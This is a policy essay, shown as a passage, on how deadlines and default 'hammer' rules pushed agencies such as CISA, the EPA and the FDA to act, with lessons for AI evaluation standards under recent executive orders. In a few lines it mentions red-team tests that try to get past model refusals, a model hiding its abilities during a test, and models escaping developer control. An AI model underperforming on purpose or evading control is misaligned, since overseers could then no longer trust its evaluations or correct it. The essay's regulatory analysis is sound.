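The act's reporting duties begin on the dates that CISA sets in the final rule, so delaying the rule harms the public. Inside Privacy's *CISA delays cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure* explains that companies need to report only once the rule takes effect. A water company that paid a ransom in November 2026 therefore owed CISA no report under the act. For each month that CISA or the budget office delays the rule, the government learns of attacks only from companies that volunteer or through narrower laws.

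As with the food rules, the delay saves companies money. It harms organisations that might have had a warning from an earlier report, but they would struggle to prove that harm in court. A hospital would have to show that another victim would have reported a particular attack, that CISA would have passed on the warning, and that the warning would have arrived in time. In practice this is close to a bare deadline, even though Congress did not prohibit lawsuits.

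Congress could easily have written a default rule here, because it had already set the 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines. It left CISA to decide which companies the law covers and which incidents count as substantial. A default rule could have answered both questions narrowly, for example by requiring operators of large pipelines and power plants to report any attack that interrupted service, starting on 4 October 2025. CISA could then have widened the duty when it finished its own rule. Instead, CISA is still improving its voluntary reporting form, and in November it added more detail on attackers' techniques. Some AI bills now before Congress would also impose no duty until an agency writes a rule.

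### Biden's order of October 2023

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave federal agencies more than a hundred dated tasks, most due within a year. In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed every task due by then, on schedule. That rate is far higher than the 47 percent Atherley found for statutory deadlines, but the White House was assessing its own administration's work. Four of the tasks show the range of outcomes it counted as completed.

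| Task | Due | What agencies did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department | 28 January 2024 | Commerce surveyed developers in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule on 11 September | Nobody finished the rule |
| Propose a rule making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | 28 January 2024 | Commerce published the proposal on 29 January | It was still a proposal when the order ended |
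| Tell agencies how to manage their own use of AI | 28 March 2024 | The budget office issued a memo on 28 March | The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 |
| Write guidelines for developing and testing AI safely | 26 July 2024 | NIST published two final guides and a draft on 26 July | The revocation did not withdraw them |

The first task came closest to a binding duty to test. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Commerce was to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations, which was more than any known model had used in 2023. The reports would cover the training, how the finished model was protected against theft, and the results of tests in which experts try to make the model do dangerous things. The White House counted the task as done in January 2024,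 after Commerce had used its powers to question developers. But that survey was a single request, and Commerce needed a rule to require reports every three months. It proposed one in September and closed the comments on 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election.

NIST's guides contained advice but no thresholds. One listed twelve risks of generative AI, such as false information and help with weapons, with about 200 suggested actions. Another covered writing AI software securely. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, drafted a guide on keeping others from misusing powerful models. It advised developers to consider likely misuse before training a model, measure the danger, and decide for themselves how much risk to accept. The institute published a second draft in January 2025, days before Biden left office. After more than a year of work, the government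 had described methods reasonably well but had not set a limit on how much help with a weapon a model could give.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, another Trump order told officials to find actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy, and to suspend or rescind them. Revoking an order ends the president's instructions, but it does not unpublish a guide or close an office. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) therefore exaggerates when it credits Trump with having "eliminated" Biden's AI policies. The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name because it rested on the Commerce Department's ordinary powers. Its voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in August 2024, did not depend on the order either.

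The pressure to finish the two proposed rules disappeared. If Commerce had finished the reporting rule, Trump could not have ended it by signing an order. The department would have had to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons that would stand up in court. Congress could have acted faster, since it can cancel rules from a president's last months by a simple majority vote if the new president signs the resolution. A rule that Commerce had proposed in January 2024 and finished by July would probably have been safe from that.

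### Trump's order of June 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials even less time. Some tasks, mostly to do with defending government computers, were due in 30 days. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to finish the work on AI models, including the classified hacking test and the framework for voluntary reviews before release. The president set this deadline without a statute behind it.

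A White House official said that the framework was finished on schedule, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but the White House had no plans to publish it, so outsiders can't check. The order called for a framework designed "with AI developers", yet Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before they met officials at the White House on 4 August. At that meeting the companies went through what Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, calls the "current draft", and it was unclear whether officials regarded it as final.

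Both accounts could be true if officials finished a version by 1 August and expected to change it. That version may not have taken much work. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the reviews the government was already running with the largest companies. If so, the deadline mainly led officials to write down an existing practice.

Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers are also unhappy with the secrecy. A company that officials haven't briefed has to decide whether to join a scheme it can't read. The order covers only hacking, so even a perfect framework would leave out biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control.

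Developers still have good reason to accept when the government invites them to a voluntary review. In June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which in effect took them off the market, and worked with the company on security before allowing them back. Such pressure can change conduct quickly, but it depends on who is in office and what worries them, and it gives developers no published standard to prepare for.

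### The Super Intelligence Force and the 31 December date

In early October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026), a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. It did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

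In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with Trump that made four commitments but set no dates for them. The force met the six companies on 3 December. Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that each company agreed, by 31 December, to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance.

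The SI Force used no legal power to impose these dates, which rest only on the companies' consent. The official text is a White House statement posted on X. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding, while Trump has called it "morally binding". A company that fails to hire an auditor by New Year's Eve would break its promise, but the accord does not make that illegal. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue firms that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor might face trouble, but that is a weak substitute for a duty to have one.

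The companies will probably meet the date, because the commitment requires so little. The full commitment in Stan's list is "Hire an external auditor," which leaves open who counts as external, which models the auditor may examine, what the auditor should look for and who sees the findings. There is also no date for finishing an audit. An AI company can sign a contract in the four weeks between 3 and 31 December, but nobody can write a decent audit standard in that time. The FDA needed almost five years to finish its rule on the independence of food auditors.

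### Why the presidents' dates were easier to meet

Presidents mostly asked for documents that officials could produce by themselves, such as guides, memos and proposals. Officials can issue these without answering thousands of comments, and such documents rarely end up in court. CISA had to produce a final rule that could withstand both public comments and lawsuits. When Biden's order required something similar, Commerce also got only as far as a proposal before it ran out of time.

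Commerce took ten and a half months to propose its reporting rule, while CISA took almost 25. But Commerce expected no more than 15 companies to be large enough to report, whereas CISA had to sort through hundreds of thousands. Few companies train the most capable AI models, so a rule for them might take less time than one that covers pipelines, hospitals and water companies together.

The White House also controls the queue at its budget office, so a president can move a document to the front. CISA's final rule is waiting there now, as the FDA's drafts once did. White House staff can choose dates that the agencies think they can meet, and they decide afterwards what counts as finished, such as a framework that the public can't read or a survey in place of a regular duty.

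Officials did the work under the AI executive orders quickly by leaving out the comments, reasons and binding text that a later president would have had to argue against, which also made it easy to undo. The cyber reporting law is slow, but it outlasted a change of president. Biden signed it, and officials under Trump still had to send a final rule to the White House, even though they have promised to cut regulation.

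Depending on the president can also affect the content of the work. By November, CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story. An evaluation standard written under that arrangement might appear promptly, but developers and the public would have less reason to trust its threshold.

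## The ban on burying hazardous waste, 1984 to 1990

Congress used a default rule for hazardous waste in 1984. It gave the EPA five and a half years to decide how companies must treat each hazardous waste before putting it in the ground. After 8 May 1990, companies could not put a waste in the ground if it still had no treatment standard. The EPA issued its last set of standards on that day, having met the four earlier deadlines. But it left the harder wastes until the end and neglected other work.

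### Why Congress distrusted the EPA

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 required the EPA to write rules by April 1978 for handling hazardous waste from the factory to the dump. The EPA issued them between 1980 and 1983, some only after a court ordered it to, according to *Hazardous Waste* (1988), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Meanwhile, chemicals leaked from sites still operating, and estimates of how much waste the country produced rose sharply.

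Lawmakers also doubted that the agency's leaders wanted to regulate. Congress investigated the EPA at length during President Reagan's first three years, as an EPA regional lawyer recalls in *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, and the EPA's administrator resigned in 1983 during a fight over documents on toxic waste clean-ups. Some of the delay came instead from the difficulty of designing the programme, which Congress's technology advisers described in 1983 as "a complex, controversial task" in *The Current Federal-State Hazardous Waste Program*.

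On 8 November 1984 Reagan signed amendments to the act with 76 deadlines, eight of which had hammers. Six hammers enforced the restrictions on land disposal, and the other two covered small waste producers and companies with temporary exemptions. Porter, the EPA official in charge of waste, called hammers typically "more draconian" than the agency's normal requirements and expected the new law to cost industry about $20 billion a year by the 1990s (Porter 1986).

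### Which wastes, and when

The amendments banned land disposal of hazardous waste by default. The ban covered landfills, waste ponds, piles, old mines and deep wells. A company could still use them if its waste met an EPA treatment standard, or if it could show that nothing harmful would escape for as long as the waste stayed hazardous. Congress also prohibited companies from storing banned waste except to build up enough for treatment or proper disposal, so a factory could not simply store its waste until the EPA wrote a treatment standard.

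Congress chose the most urgent wastes itself. Dioxins, which are highly toxic by-products of chemical manufacturing, and solvents came first. The "California list" wastes came next, mostly liquids with high levels of cyanide, toxic metals, acid or certain chlorinated chemicals. Congress took this list from California's rules, so it could put specific concentrations in the statute, such as 500 milligrams of lead per litre.

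The EPA had to rank all the other hazardous wastes on its list by danger and volume and divide them into thirds. It published the ranking in May 1986, more than five months before the deadline.

| Group | Due | Rule issued | Did a default take effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | 7 November 1986 | No |
| California list | 8 July 1987 | 8 July 1987 | Yes. Congress's ban applied to liquids with cyanide or toxic metals and to some dilute wastewaters |
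| First third | 8 August 1988 | 8 August 1988, published 17 August | Yes. The soft hammer applied to many wastes, including discarded commercial chemicals |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | In force 8 June 1989, published 23 June | Yes. The soft hammer applied to the wastes in this group that the EPA left without a standard |
| Last third | 8 May 1990 | 8 May 1990, published 1 June | No |
| Wastes listed after November 1984 | Six months after listing | From August 1992 | Congress provided none |

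If EPA set no standard for solvents, dioxins or the California list by the deadline, the default was an outright ban on their land disposal. The first two thirds of the remaining listed wastes faced only a weaker restriction, the "soft hammer", until May 1990, when the "hard hammer" would ban land disposal of any waste still without a standard. The dates come mainly from EPA's *Chronology of Rules and Regulations Published in the Federal Register* (2020).

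The EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988) explains how the soft hammer worked. Suppose a chemical company wanted to throw away a drum of unsold pesticide in September 1988 and the EPA had set no standard for it. The company could bury the drum, but only in a landfill with two liners, a system for collecting leaks, and groundwater monitoring. It also had to certify to the EPA that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative to burial. If some useful treatment was available, the company had to pay for the best practical one before burying the drum.

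The EPA interpreted the law's reference to a "facility" with two liners to mean the individual landfill unit rather than the whole site. A federal appeals court upheld that reading in 1989, according to EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Second Third Scheduled Wastes* (1989). Judges gave agencies more room to interpret unclear laws then than they do now, so a Congress writing a default rule today should define such words itself.

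### Hard and soft hammers compared

The EPA met all five deadlines in the table that were backed by a default. GAO found that by April 1988 the agency had finished three of the four hammer tasks then due, but only 24 of the 62 other tasks. The gap in on-time work was wider, because GAO counted late work as finished, including the rules on exporting hazardous waste, which the EPA issued nine months late.

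Four cases are too few to prove much, and Congress may have attached hammers to the tasks it cared about most, which the EPA might have put first anyway. The wastes added to the list after 1984 make a better comparison. The same act required the EPA to write the same kind of standard for each of them within six months of listing it, but set no default, and the EPA missed those dates. The Environmental Defense Fund sued and won a timetable in a consent decree, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. The EPA finished the last of four follow-up rules in 1998. The hammers probably caused part of this delay, since the same office was busy with the wastes that had them.

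The soft hammer did much less than the hard one to make the EPA finish. The law required standards for at least two-thirds of the scheduled wastes by June 1989, but the May 1990 rule covered 349 listed wastes, and GAO had counted only about 455 on the EPA's whole list. Even if some of the 349 already had a standard for one form of the waste, the EPA had clearly left most of the list until the hard hammer was due. Its 1988 rule set no standards for any of the discarded commercial chemicals in that group.

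The EPA could also rearrange its timetable. In 1988 it moved waste that was both hazardous and radioactive into the last third of the schedule without asking for public comment, saying the schedule was entirely at its discretion. But it could not move anything past May 1990, because Congress had fixed that date in the statute.

Another gap in the soft hammer was that it restricted landfills and ponds but not deep wells. According to EPA (1990), of the wastes covered by the final rule, companies disposed of nearly 25 million tons a year on land, including 21 million tons in deep wells. A company that already used a well could keep pumping untreated waste into it until the EPA set a standard or the hard hammer took effect.

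The default for the California list worked better than the soft hammer. The EPA never wrote treatment standards for the cyanide and metal liquids on the list, so the limits in the statute applied. They were crude, and the EPA published data within weeks that supported stricter ones, but companies knew on the first day which liquids they could not bury. Later EPA rules replaced the list. If a state has already written usable limits, Congress can borrow them instead of having to invent the technical detail of a default, which is Sylvester's main worry about hammers.

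### How the EPA set the standards

The EPA had to set a limit for each harmful chemical in each waste. In January 1986 it proposed to base the limits partly on risk. Staff would start with the amount of a chemical that a person could safely drink from a well, then work backwards through the groundwater and soil to the amount that could safely leak from the waste. This method requires agreement on a safe dose and on how chemicals move underground, where conditions vary greatly between landfills.

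By November the EPA had dropped risk in favour of what treatment plants could achieve. It called this the "best demonstrated available technology". The 1988 rule describes the method:

1. Staff grouped wastes that companies could treat in the same way.
2. They collected results from treatment plants and discarded data from badly run or badly measured tests.
3. They corrected for chemicals that the laboratory had failed to detect. If a test found 0.2 milligrams per kilogram but usually detected only half of what was there, they recorded 0.4.
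4. They compared the average results statistically to see whether one technology did significantly better.
5. If the winner was commercially available and treated the waste substantially, its performance became the basis of the standard.

The EPA usually set a limit that treated waste had to meet, and a company could meet it with any treatment except dilution. The best technology for oily wastes and solvents was often incineration. For metals, which do not burn away, it was often mixing the waste with a material that locks the metal in place.

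The EPA matched its test to the treatment. For chemicals that a plant could destroy, it measured how much remained in the waste. For metals, it used a leaching test, which shows how much would wash out. In 1986 it had also used the leaching test for solvents, because it had no good data on total amounts. By 1988 it had the data and switched to total amounts for the new wastes. The early standards were therefore rougher, but companies did not have to wait for the better test to start treating solvents.

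Meeting a technology-based standard doesn't establish that the treated waste is safe. If the best treatment is poor, people near the landfill still face a risk, and if it is very good, companies may pay to clean waste that was already harmless. But the method let the EPA set a numerical limit for each waste without arguing over how much risk the public should bear.

The same approach could help with AI. Section 1 suggested that the hardest part of writing an evaluation standard would be setting the threshold at which a developer must act. A regulator could instead test the safeguards on the leading models and require every developer to match the best result, for example on how often testers can get past a model's refusals to help with a biological weapon. This would work only for dangers that some developer already controls well. The requirement would also need frequent updating, and the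 best developers would have a reason to hide how well their safeguards could work.

### What the courts changed

Companies and campaigners sued over the rules. In *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. EPA* (1989), several groups argued that the EPA should have based its standards on risk. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that technology-based standards were a reasonable choice but that the EPA had not properly explained why it preferred them. The EPA published a fuller explanation in February 1990 and kept its method.

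The challenge to the May 1990 rule did more damage. That rule covered wastes that count as hazardous because of a property, such as being corrosive or catching fire easily, whatever process they came from. In many cases, the EPA had let companies bury such a waste once they had removed the property. For example, a company could neutralise an acid and then dispose of it on land, even if the waste also contained a toxic solvent.

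Waste companies, industry groups and environmental organisations all sued, and in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1992) the Washington court ruled that treatment must also deal with the other harmful chemicals in the waste. The EPA had to reopen those treatment standards, and it did so as part of the rules it was already writing for newly listed wastes.

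In March 1996 Congress passed a law whose main purpose, according to EPA (1996), was to restore the EPA's 1990 approach for wastewater that companies collect and manage centrally. By then companies had been unsure for more than three years what the rules for that water would be.

By the test in section 1, most of the programme was workable. The EPA met its deadlines, the courts left the technology-based method in place, and companies had to treat waste they had previously buried untreated. The part of the 1990 rule on hazardous properties was rushed by section 1's definition, because the EPA had to rewrite it after losing in court. I doubt haste was the main cause of that loss, since the EPA had deliberately chosen its interpretation of the act.

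The EPA's haste did show in its handling of the liquid that seeps out of landfills. It published the second half of its 1988 proposal on 17 May, 83 days before the final rule was due, and said there that the liquid counted as every listed waste that had gone into the landfill. Landfill operators replied that they might then have to meet dozens of standards at once, some of them incompatible, and that the EPA had not checked whether the country had enough treatment plants for the liquid. The EPA went ahead in August. It suspended part of its interpretation the following January, and in February it moved liquid from mixed wastes into the last third of its schedule so that it could study the problem.

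Firms had very little notice too. The 1988 rule took effect on 8 August, nine days before the Federal Register printed it.

Less is certain about what happened at the dumps. In 1990 the EPA expected its standards to require treatment of seven million tons of waste a year at surface sites and 34 million tons from deep wells. But GAO had found in 1988 that the agency lacked reliable national figures on hazardous waste and that only about half of land disposal sites complied with existing rules on groundwater monitoring, closure and insurance against clean-up costs.

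### Waivers for lack of treatment plants

Congress let the EPA postpone the ban for a particular waste by up to two years if the country lacked enough treatment capacity. A company could also get a one-year extension, renewable once, if it had signed a contract for new capacity but could not get that capacity in time for reasons outside its control.

The EPA used the national waivers widely. For the 1988 group, it first proposed two-year waivers for more than a dozen wastes. After a new survey of treatment plants found more incinerator capacity than the agency had expected, it cut the list in May to eight, mostly from oil refineries, steel mills and chlorine plants. It also proposed to end some waivers it had granted in 1986 and 1987. After November 1988, companies with a waiver had to use landfills and ponds with double liners, so the waste did not go back to the worst sites.

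Because of the waivers, the rule of May 1990 did not fully apply until May 1992. I think they also made the hard hammer credible. Without them, a refinery with no incinerator to use would have had to shut down in 1990 or ask Congress for more time, and Congress might well have given more time to every company. The waivers let the EPA give that refinery more time while keeping the ban in force for companies that had a treatment plant available.

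The waivers did not solve every case. Some of the waste that was both radioactive and hazardous could not be treated at any plant, and the law did not allow its owners to bury it or store it indefinitely. In August 1991 the EPA had to publish a policy on how it would handle companies that broke the storage rule because they had no legal option.

### The work the EPA put off

The EPA met its hammer dates partly by neglecting other duties. It had estimated that about 2,500 of the country's 5,000 hazardous waste sites might be leaking. In 1984 Congress had given it new power to make the owners clean up, but had set no deadline. By 1988 the EPA had got very few sites cleaned up and had not set a goal for clean-ups, and GAO warned that the programme might last until 2025. The EPA thought about 800 of the sites might end up in Superfund, the federal programme for abandoned dumps, where taxpayers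 could have to pay.

The staff shortage continued after GAO's first review. In 1990 GAO reported that the EPA's regional offices had used an estimated 118 staff years to oversee clean-ups in the previous year, when they needed more than 300.

Work on closing old sites safely also suffered. Many landfill owners decided to shut rather than meet the stricter standards, and a careless closure can let chemicals drain into drinking water. Congress had set dates for deciding on operating permits but none for approving closures, so the EPA worked on the permits first. The former director of its waste office told GAO that she had also suspended work on listing several new wastes, including two weedkillers, because the work would take too many staff for too little benefit.

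Hammers did not cause all of this. The permit dates had no hammers, and the acting director who followed said some of the neglected tasks were slow because they were complicated or drew a lot of public comment. The EPA also had more money. Its direct spending on hazardous waste almost doubled after inflation between 1984 and 1988, from about $94 million to $186 million. But even the larger budget was not enough to meet 76 deadlines, and when managers had to choose, they put the ones with consequences for lateness first.

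The hammer on exemptions shows that a default can make an agency decide without ensuring that it decides well. Companies had asked the EPA to remove 150 wastes from the hazardous list and had temporary exemptions while they waited. These exemptions would end in November 1986 unless the EPA had ruled on the requests by then. It ruled on 147 in time, and the other three exemptions lapsed. Florini, Denison and Rathbun (1989), of the Environmental Defense Fund, criticised how the EPA decided such requests, partly for paying too little attention to the new land disposal rules.

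The ban later hindered clean-ups. In 1997 GAO reported that applying the land disposal standards to waste from old sites could have negative effects. A company that digs up contaminated soil may have to treat it to the standard for fresh factory waste, and can often save money by leaving the soil in place.

GAO thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on a long-term plan, with measurable goals that the EPA would agree on with Congress and report on regularly. Such a plan might have protected the clean-ups, but Congress had written the deadlines because it did not trust the EPA to set its own pace, and GAO had found little sign of measurable goals in the agency's existing plans.

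### Why the hammer worked here

The EPA knew from the start what it had to cover. The hammers applied only to wastes that it had listed or defined by November 1984, and each waste had a code and a description. The EPA added only five wastes to the list between 1980 and 1988. Officials could therefore divide up the work years ahead, and companies could look up whether the ban would apply to them.

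Treatment methods also existed, so the EPA only had to test and compare them. Incinerators were already burning solvents, and steel mills were recovering metals from furnace dust.

The EPA struggled to write rules for dangers it had no good way to measure. In the late 1970s it considered defining waste as hazardous if it caused cancer or carried infection, but gave up because it could not find suitable tests. In 1984 Congress ordered it to improve its toxicity test by March 1987, but set no default rule to take effect if it missed the deadline. The EPA finished in March 1990, three years late, and added 25 chemicals instead of the planned 38. A default rule might have sped up the work, but it could not have supplied the missing science.

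Industry also needed the standards. Without a standard, a company faced bans on both burying and storing its waste, so it lost the usual advantage of delay. Companies gave the EPA data and comments, and firms that ran incinerators had reason to want strict treatment rules that would bring them customers. Few companies wanted the ban itself. In 1990, Congress chose a milder default for toxic air pollution, under which permit officials set limits for one plant at a time.

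AI developers would be in a similar position if a law barred them from releasing new frontier models after a certain date unless an evaluation standard was in force. They would badly need the standard and could help write it, since they have most of the data. The other conditions are harder to meet. Testers have methods for some dangers, such as help with hacking, but much weaker ones for others, such as a model hiding its abilities during a test. A list of dangers that Congress fixed in 2027 would go out of date much faster than a list of factory wastes. Congress could let the regulator add dangers later, but it would need to set a default for those too. The wastes that the EPA added after 1984 had a six-month deadline but no default, and some waited about six years for a standard.

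## Nutrition labels, 1990 to 1993

In a 1990 law on food labels, Congress used the FDA's own proposed rules as the default, rather than writing the default rules itself as it had for hazardous waste. If the FDA had not issued final rules by 8 November 1992, the proposed rules would become final. The FDA missed that date, so they became law. Two months later it replaced them with the rules that introduced the Nutrition Facts panel now on American food packages.

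### The act and its default

Since the early 1970s the FDA had required nutrition information only on foods whose makers made nutritional claims. In July 1990 it proposed a compulsory label. The White House opposed a bill on the same subject as unnecessary because the FDA was already acting (Bush 1990, *Statement of Administration Policy*), but Congress passed it, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 8 November. William Hubbard, an FDA policy official who worked on the label, thought lawmakers wanted some of the credit. He recalled in an oral history that the agency then had to throw out its 1990 draft and write a new one to fit the law (FDA 2005, *History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*).

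The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 gave the FDA 12 months to propose rules and 24 months to finish them. Congress listed the main items for the label, including calories, fat, cholesterol, sodium, sugars and protein. It left the FDA to set serving sizes and to design a panel that was easy to understand and showed shoppers how a food fit into a whole day's diet. The FDA also had to define six words used on packages (free, low, light, reduced, less and high) and decide whether the science supported ten claimed links between nutrients and health, such as calcium and osteoporosis.

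Companies had to comply six months after the FDA issued final rules or, if the FDA missed its deadline, six months after the drafts became final. The FDA could postpone most of these duties by up to a year to avoid undue economic hardship.

Food companies also stood to gain, because once the rules took effect, states could no longer keep nutrition labelling requirements that differed from the federal ones. The Grocery Manufacturers Association supported a national label, and Hubbard doubts that the reform would have happened if the large food processors had opposed it.

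### The deadline passes

The FDA published its main proposals, which filled 513 pages of the Federal Register, on 27 November 1991, 19 days late. It issued more proposals in July 1992, held three public hearings and reviewed over 40,000 comments. Hubbard recalls that the agency sent its final rules to the White House budget office early that autumn. Officials there thought the rules were too strict, and Kraft and other companies complained about definitions and type size.

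The most serious opposition came from the Agriculture Department, which regulates meat and poultry. The act did not cover those foods, but Agriculture Secretary Edward Madigan, who had supported the bill in Congress, had decided to adopt the new label for them so that all foods would match. The FDA wanted the panel to show each nutrient as a percentage of a person's daily needs. Agriculture officials objected that people's needs differ, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush to Seek to End Feud Over Food Labeling Rules*. They also wanted to let companies call a product "light" if it was low in sodium but not in fat (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Critics accused the department of protecting the meat industry.

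The deadline fell on a Sunday. By Monday the two departments still could not agree, and the White House let the year-old proposals become final, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Food Label Rules Take Effect as Dietary Fat Dispute Is Unsettled*. Companies did not have to comply until 8 May 1993.

Bush, who had just lost the presidential election, then called in Madigan and Health Secretary Louis Sullivan, whose department includes the FDA. By Hubbard's account, the FDA had sent the White House about ten cleanly printed pages showing slightly different versions of its label, and a poor fax of the Agriculture Department's, and Bush picked one of the FDA's. Hubbard was not in the room and misremembers when the rules came out, so these details may be unreliable, but the outcome is not in doubt. On 2 December Sullivan announced that foods regulated by either department would carry the same panel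 (HHS's *Labeling for Processed Foods*, 1992). The FDA published the final rules on 6 January 1993, two weeks before Bush left office.

### Replacing a draft that had become law

By then the FDA had two sets of rules. The drafts were legally final, but the agency preferred the version it had written after reading the comments. *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993) gives the FDA's reasons for withdrawing the drafts without the usual round of public comments. Another round would have taken at least several months, and the act's restrictions on health claims would begin in May regardless. Meanwhile, companies might have printed labels to match the drafts and then had to reprint them.

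The agency considered calling its new rules "interim", but feared that companies would put off relabelling until it issued permanent ones. It also rejected leaving the drafts in place, because that would have ignored problems that commenters had found. Instead it revoked the drafts at once, relying on the "good cause" exception, and published the new rules in the same issue of the Federal Register. It accepted comments for 30 days, but only on technical points.

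The FDA argued that the hammer had not ended its original rulemaking, so it was free to complete it. Congress had not said so in the act, and could have avoided the question by making the drafts final only "until the agency issues its own rules". Revoking the drafts also weakened them as a fallback, because a court that cancelled the January rules would have had to undo the revocation to bring the drafts back.

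### How the default strengthened the FDA

In the main study of the episode, *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* (1995), Magill concluded that the hammer pushed the FDA to settle the key issues and considerably strengthened it against both the food industry and the rest of the executive branch. In a passage that Lipton quotes, Magill writes that the agency gained at every stage of the process.

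Once the FDA had published its drafts, everyone had to treat them as the likely law. A company that disliked a definition could get it changed only through a final rule, so stalling would have left the company with that definition. That gave companies a reason to send the FDA specific objections and data, and the FDA could reject a bad suggestion without risking the whole reform.

The budget office also lost part of its usual power to stop a rule by delaying it. When it held the final rules past 8 November 1992, the FDA's earlier drafts became law. Bush could still have ordered the FDA to write a weaker replacement, but he would have had to do it openly, and quickly, because companies had to obey the drafts starting in May 1993.

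But the hammer was only one of the FDA's advantages. Hubbard gives much of the credit to Sullivan, who was willing to argue the FDA's case to the president, and to favourable press coverage. Hubbard also says Bush's officials worried that the incoming Clinton administration might redo the rules. The hammer did not bind the Agriculture Department, which could have gone back to a separate label for meat. In Magill's account, the hammer strengthened an agency that already wanted to change food labels. It would have done much less for consumers if the FDA's leaders had opposed the reform.

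### What the deadline cost

The FDA habitually missed its deadlines, but the hammer put food labels at or near the top of its agenda. As a result, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary of Magill's findings, the agency neglected some of its other duties, left decisions to lower-level staff and arguably had too little time to resolve certain scientific questions. Hubbard remembers staff working nights and weekends. That effort is hard to repeat, and an agency could not count on it if several hammers were due at once.

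The fixed date also caused the awkward two months in which the draft rules were law. The FDA had finished its final rules by the deadline and the remaining dispute was political, so a short extension would have avoided them. But if the FDA or the president could have moved the date, the Agriculture Department would have had less reason to settle in November and could have asked for more time again.

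Congress allowed more flexibility once the rules were issued. The FDA used the hardship clause to delay the labelling duties until 8 May 1994, a year after the original date. Sullivan estimated that changing hundreds of thousands of labels would cost the industry about $2 billion. Like the EPA's waivers for hazardous waste, the delay gave companies more time to comply but kept the requirement in place.

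### Whether the rules lasted

The label rules were workable by the test in section 1. The FDA issued them 59 days after the statutory deadline, within the three months allowed. Their main requirements survived, and nearly all processed foods had to carry the panel.

The FDA did far better with nutrition labels than with its later food safety rules, which had no hammer, but the comparison somewhat overstates the hammer's effect. Officials had started work on the label in 1989, before the act, and the food industry wanted a national standard. Magill credits the hammer with only part of the speed.

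The FDA proposed a major update to the panel in 2014 and issued it in 2016, and the new version took effect in 2020 and 2021, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Among other changes, companies now have to list added sugars separately. Congress had exempted restaurants in 1990, but in 2010 it ordered large chains to put calories on their menus. The FDA's rules for doing so took effect in 2018.

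The panel's effect on what people eat is harder to establish. Companies changed their labels across the country at about the same time, so researchers had no similar group of shoppers without the panel for comparison. People who read labels also tend to already care more about their diet. In 2005, Hubbard thought the panel had put too much emphasis on fat and too little on calories. More time might not have prevented this, since the nutrition field was focused mostly on fat when the panel was designed.

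### Whether a weak draft could defeat the design

Congress could write this default without working out serving sizes or the meaning of "light," because the FDA's specialists did that in the drafts. Companies could read the drafts almost a year before they became final. This answers Sylvester's worry that legislators will write bad technical rules.

The default works only if the agency has published a draft. The act required the FDA to propose rules within 12 months but set no penalty if it failed. If the FDA had proposed nothing, there would have been nothing to make final in November 1992, and someone would have had to sue to enforce the deadline. It is unclear whether companies would have had any duty to label their food. A court might have required them to print Congress's list of nutrients starting in May 1993, without official serving sizes, or it might have ruled that the duty had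 never begun.

An unwilling agency could also have published a weak draft and waited for it to become law. The act gave some protection against this, because only drafts issued "in accordance with" its instructions could become final. A draft that left out serving sizes would arguably not have qualified. But the act did not say how little fat a "light" food must contain, so the FDA could have written the loose definition that meat producers wanted. It could also have dropped a nutrient from Congress's list by finding that shoppers did not need that information to eat healthily. Industry would then have had reason to stall, because delay would have made the weak draft final.

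The act made it even easier for the FDA to avoid writing binding rules for fresh fruit, vegetables and fish. Shops could follow voluntary guidelines, and the FDA had to write binding rules only if it found that too few shops were complying. The hammer applied only to those binding rules, so the FDA could avoid it by finding that compliance was good enough.

An AI law could use the same design. For example, it could order the Commerce Department to publish a draft evaluation standard within one year, and make that draft final a year later if nothing better had replaced it. If the draft resembled the guide on measuring uplift that NIST published in November 2026, it would cover how to test a model but not which result should stop a release. Congress would have to require the draft to include a cut-off, and write a separate default in case no draft appeared. The law would also need a quick way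 to update the draft after it became final, since tests for AI models go out of date much faster than food labels.

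## Toxic air pollution standards since 1990

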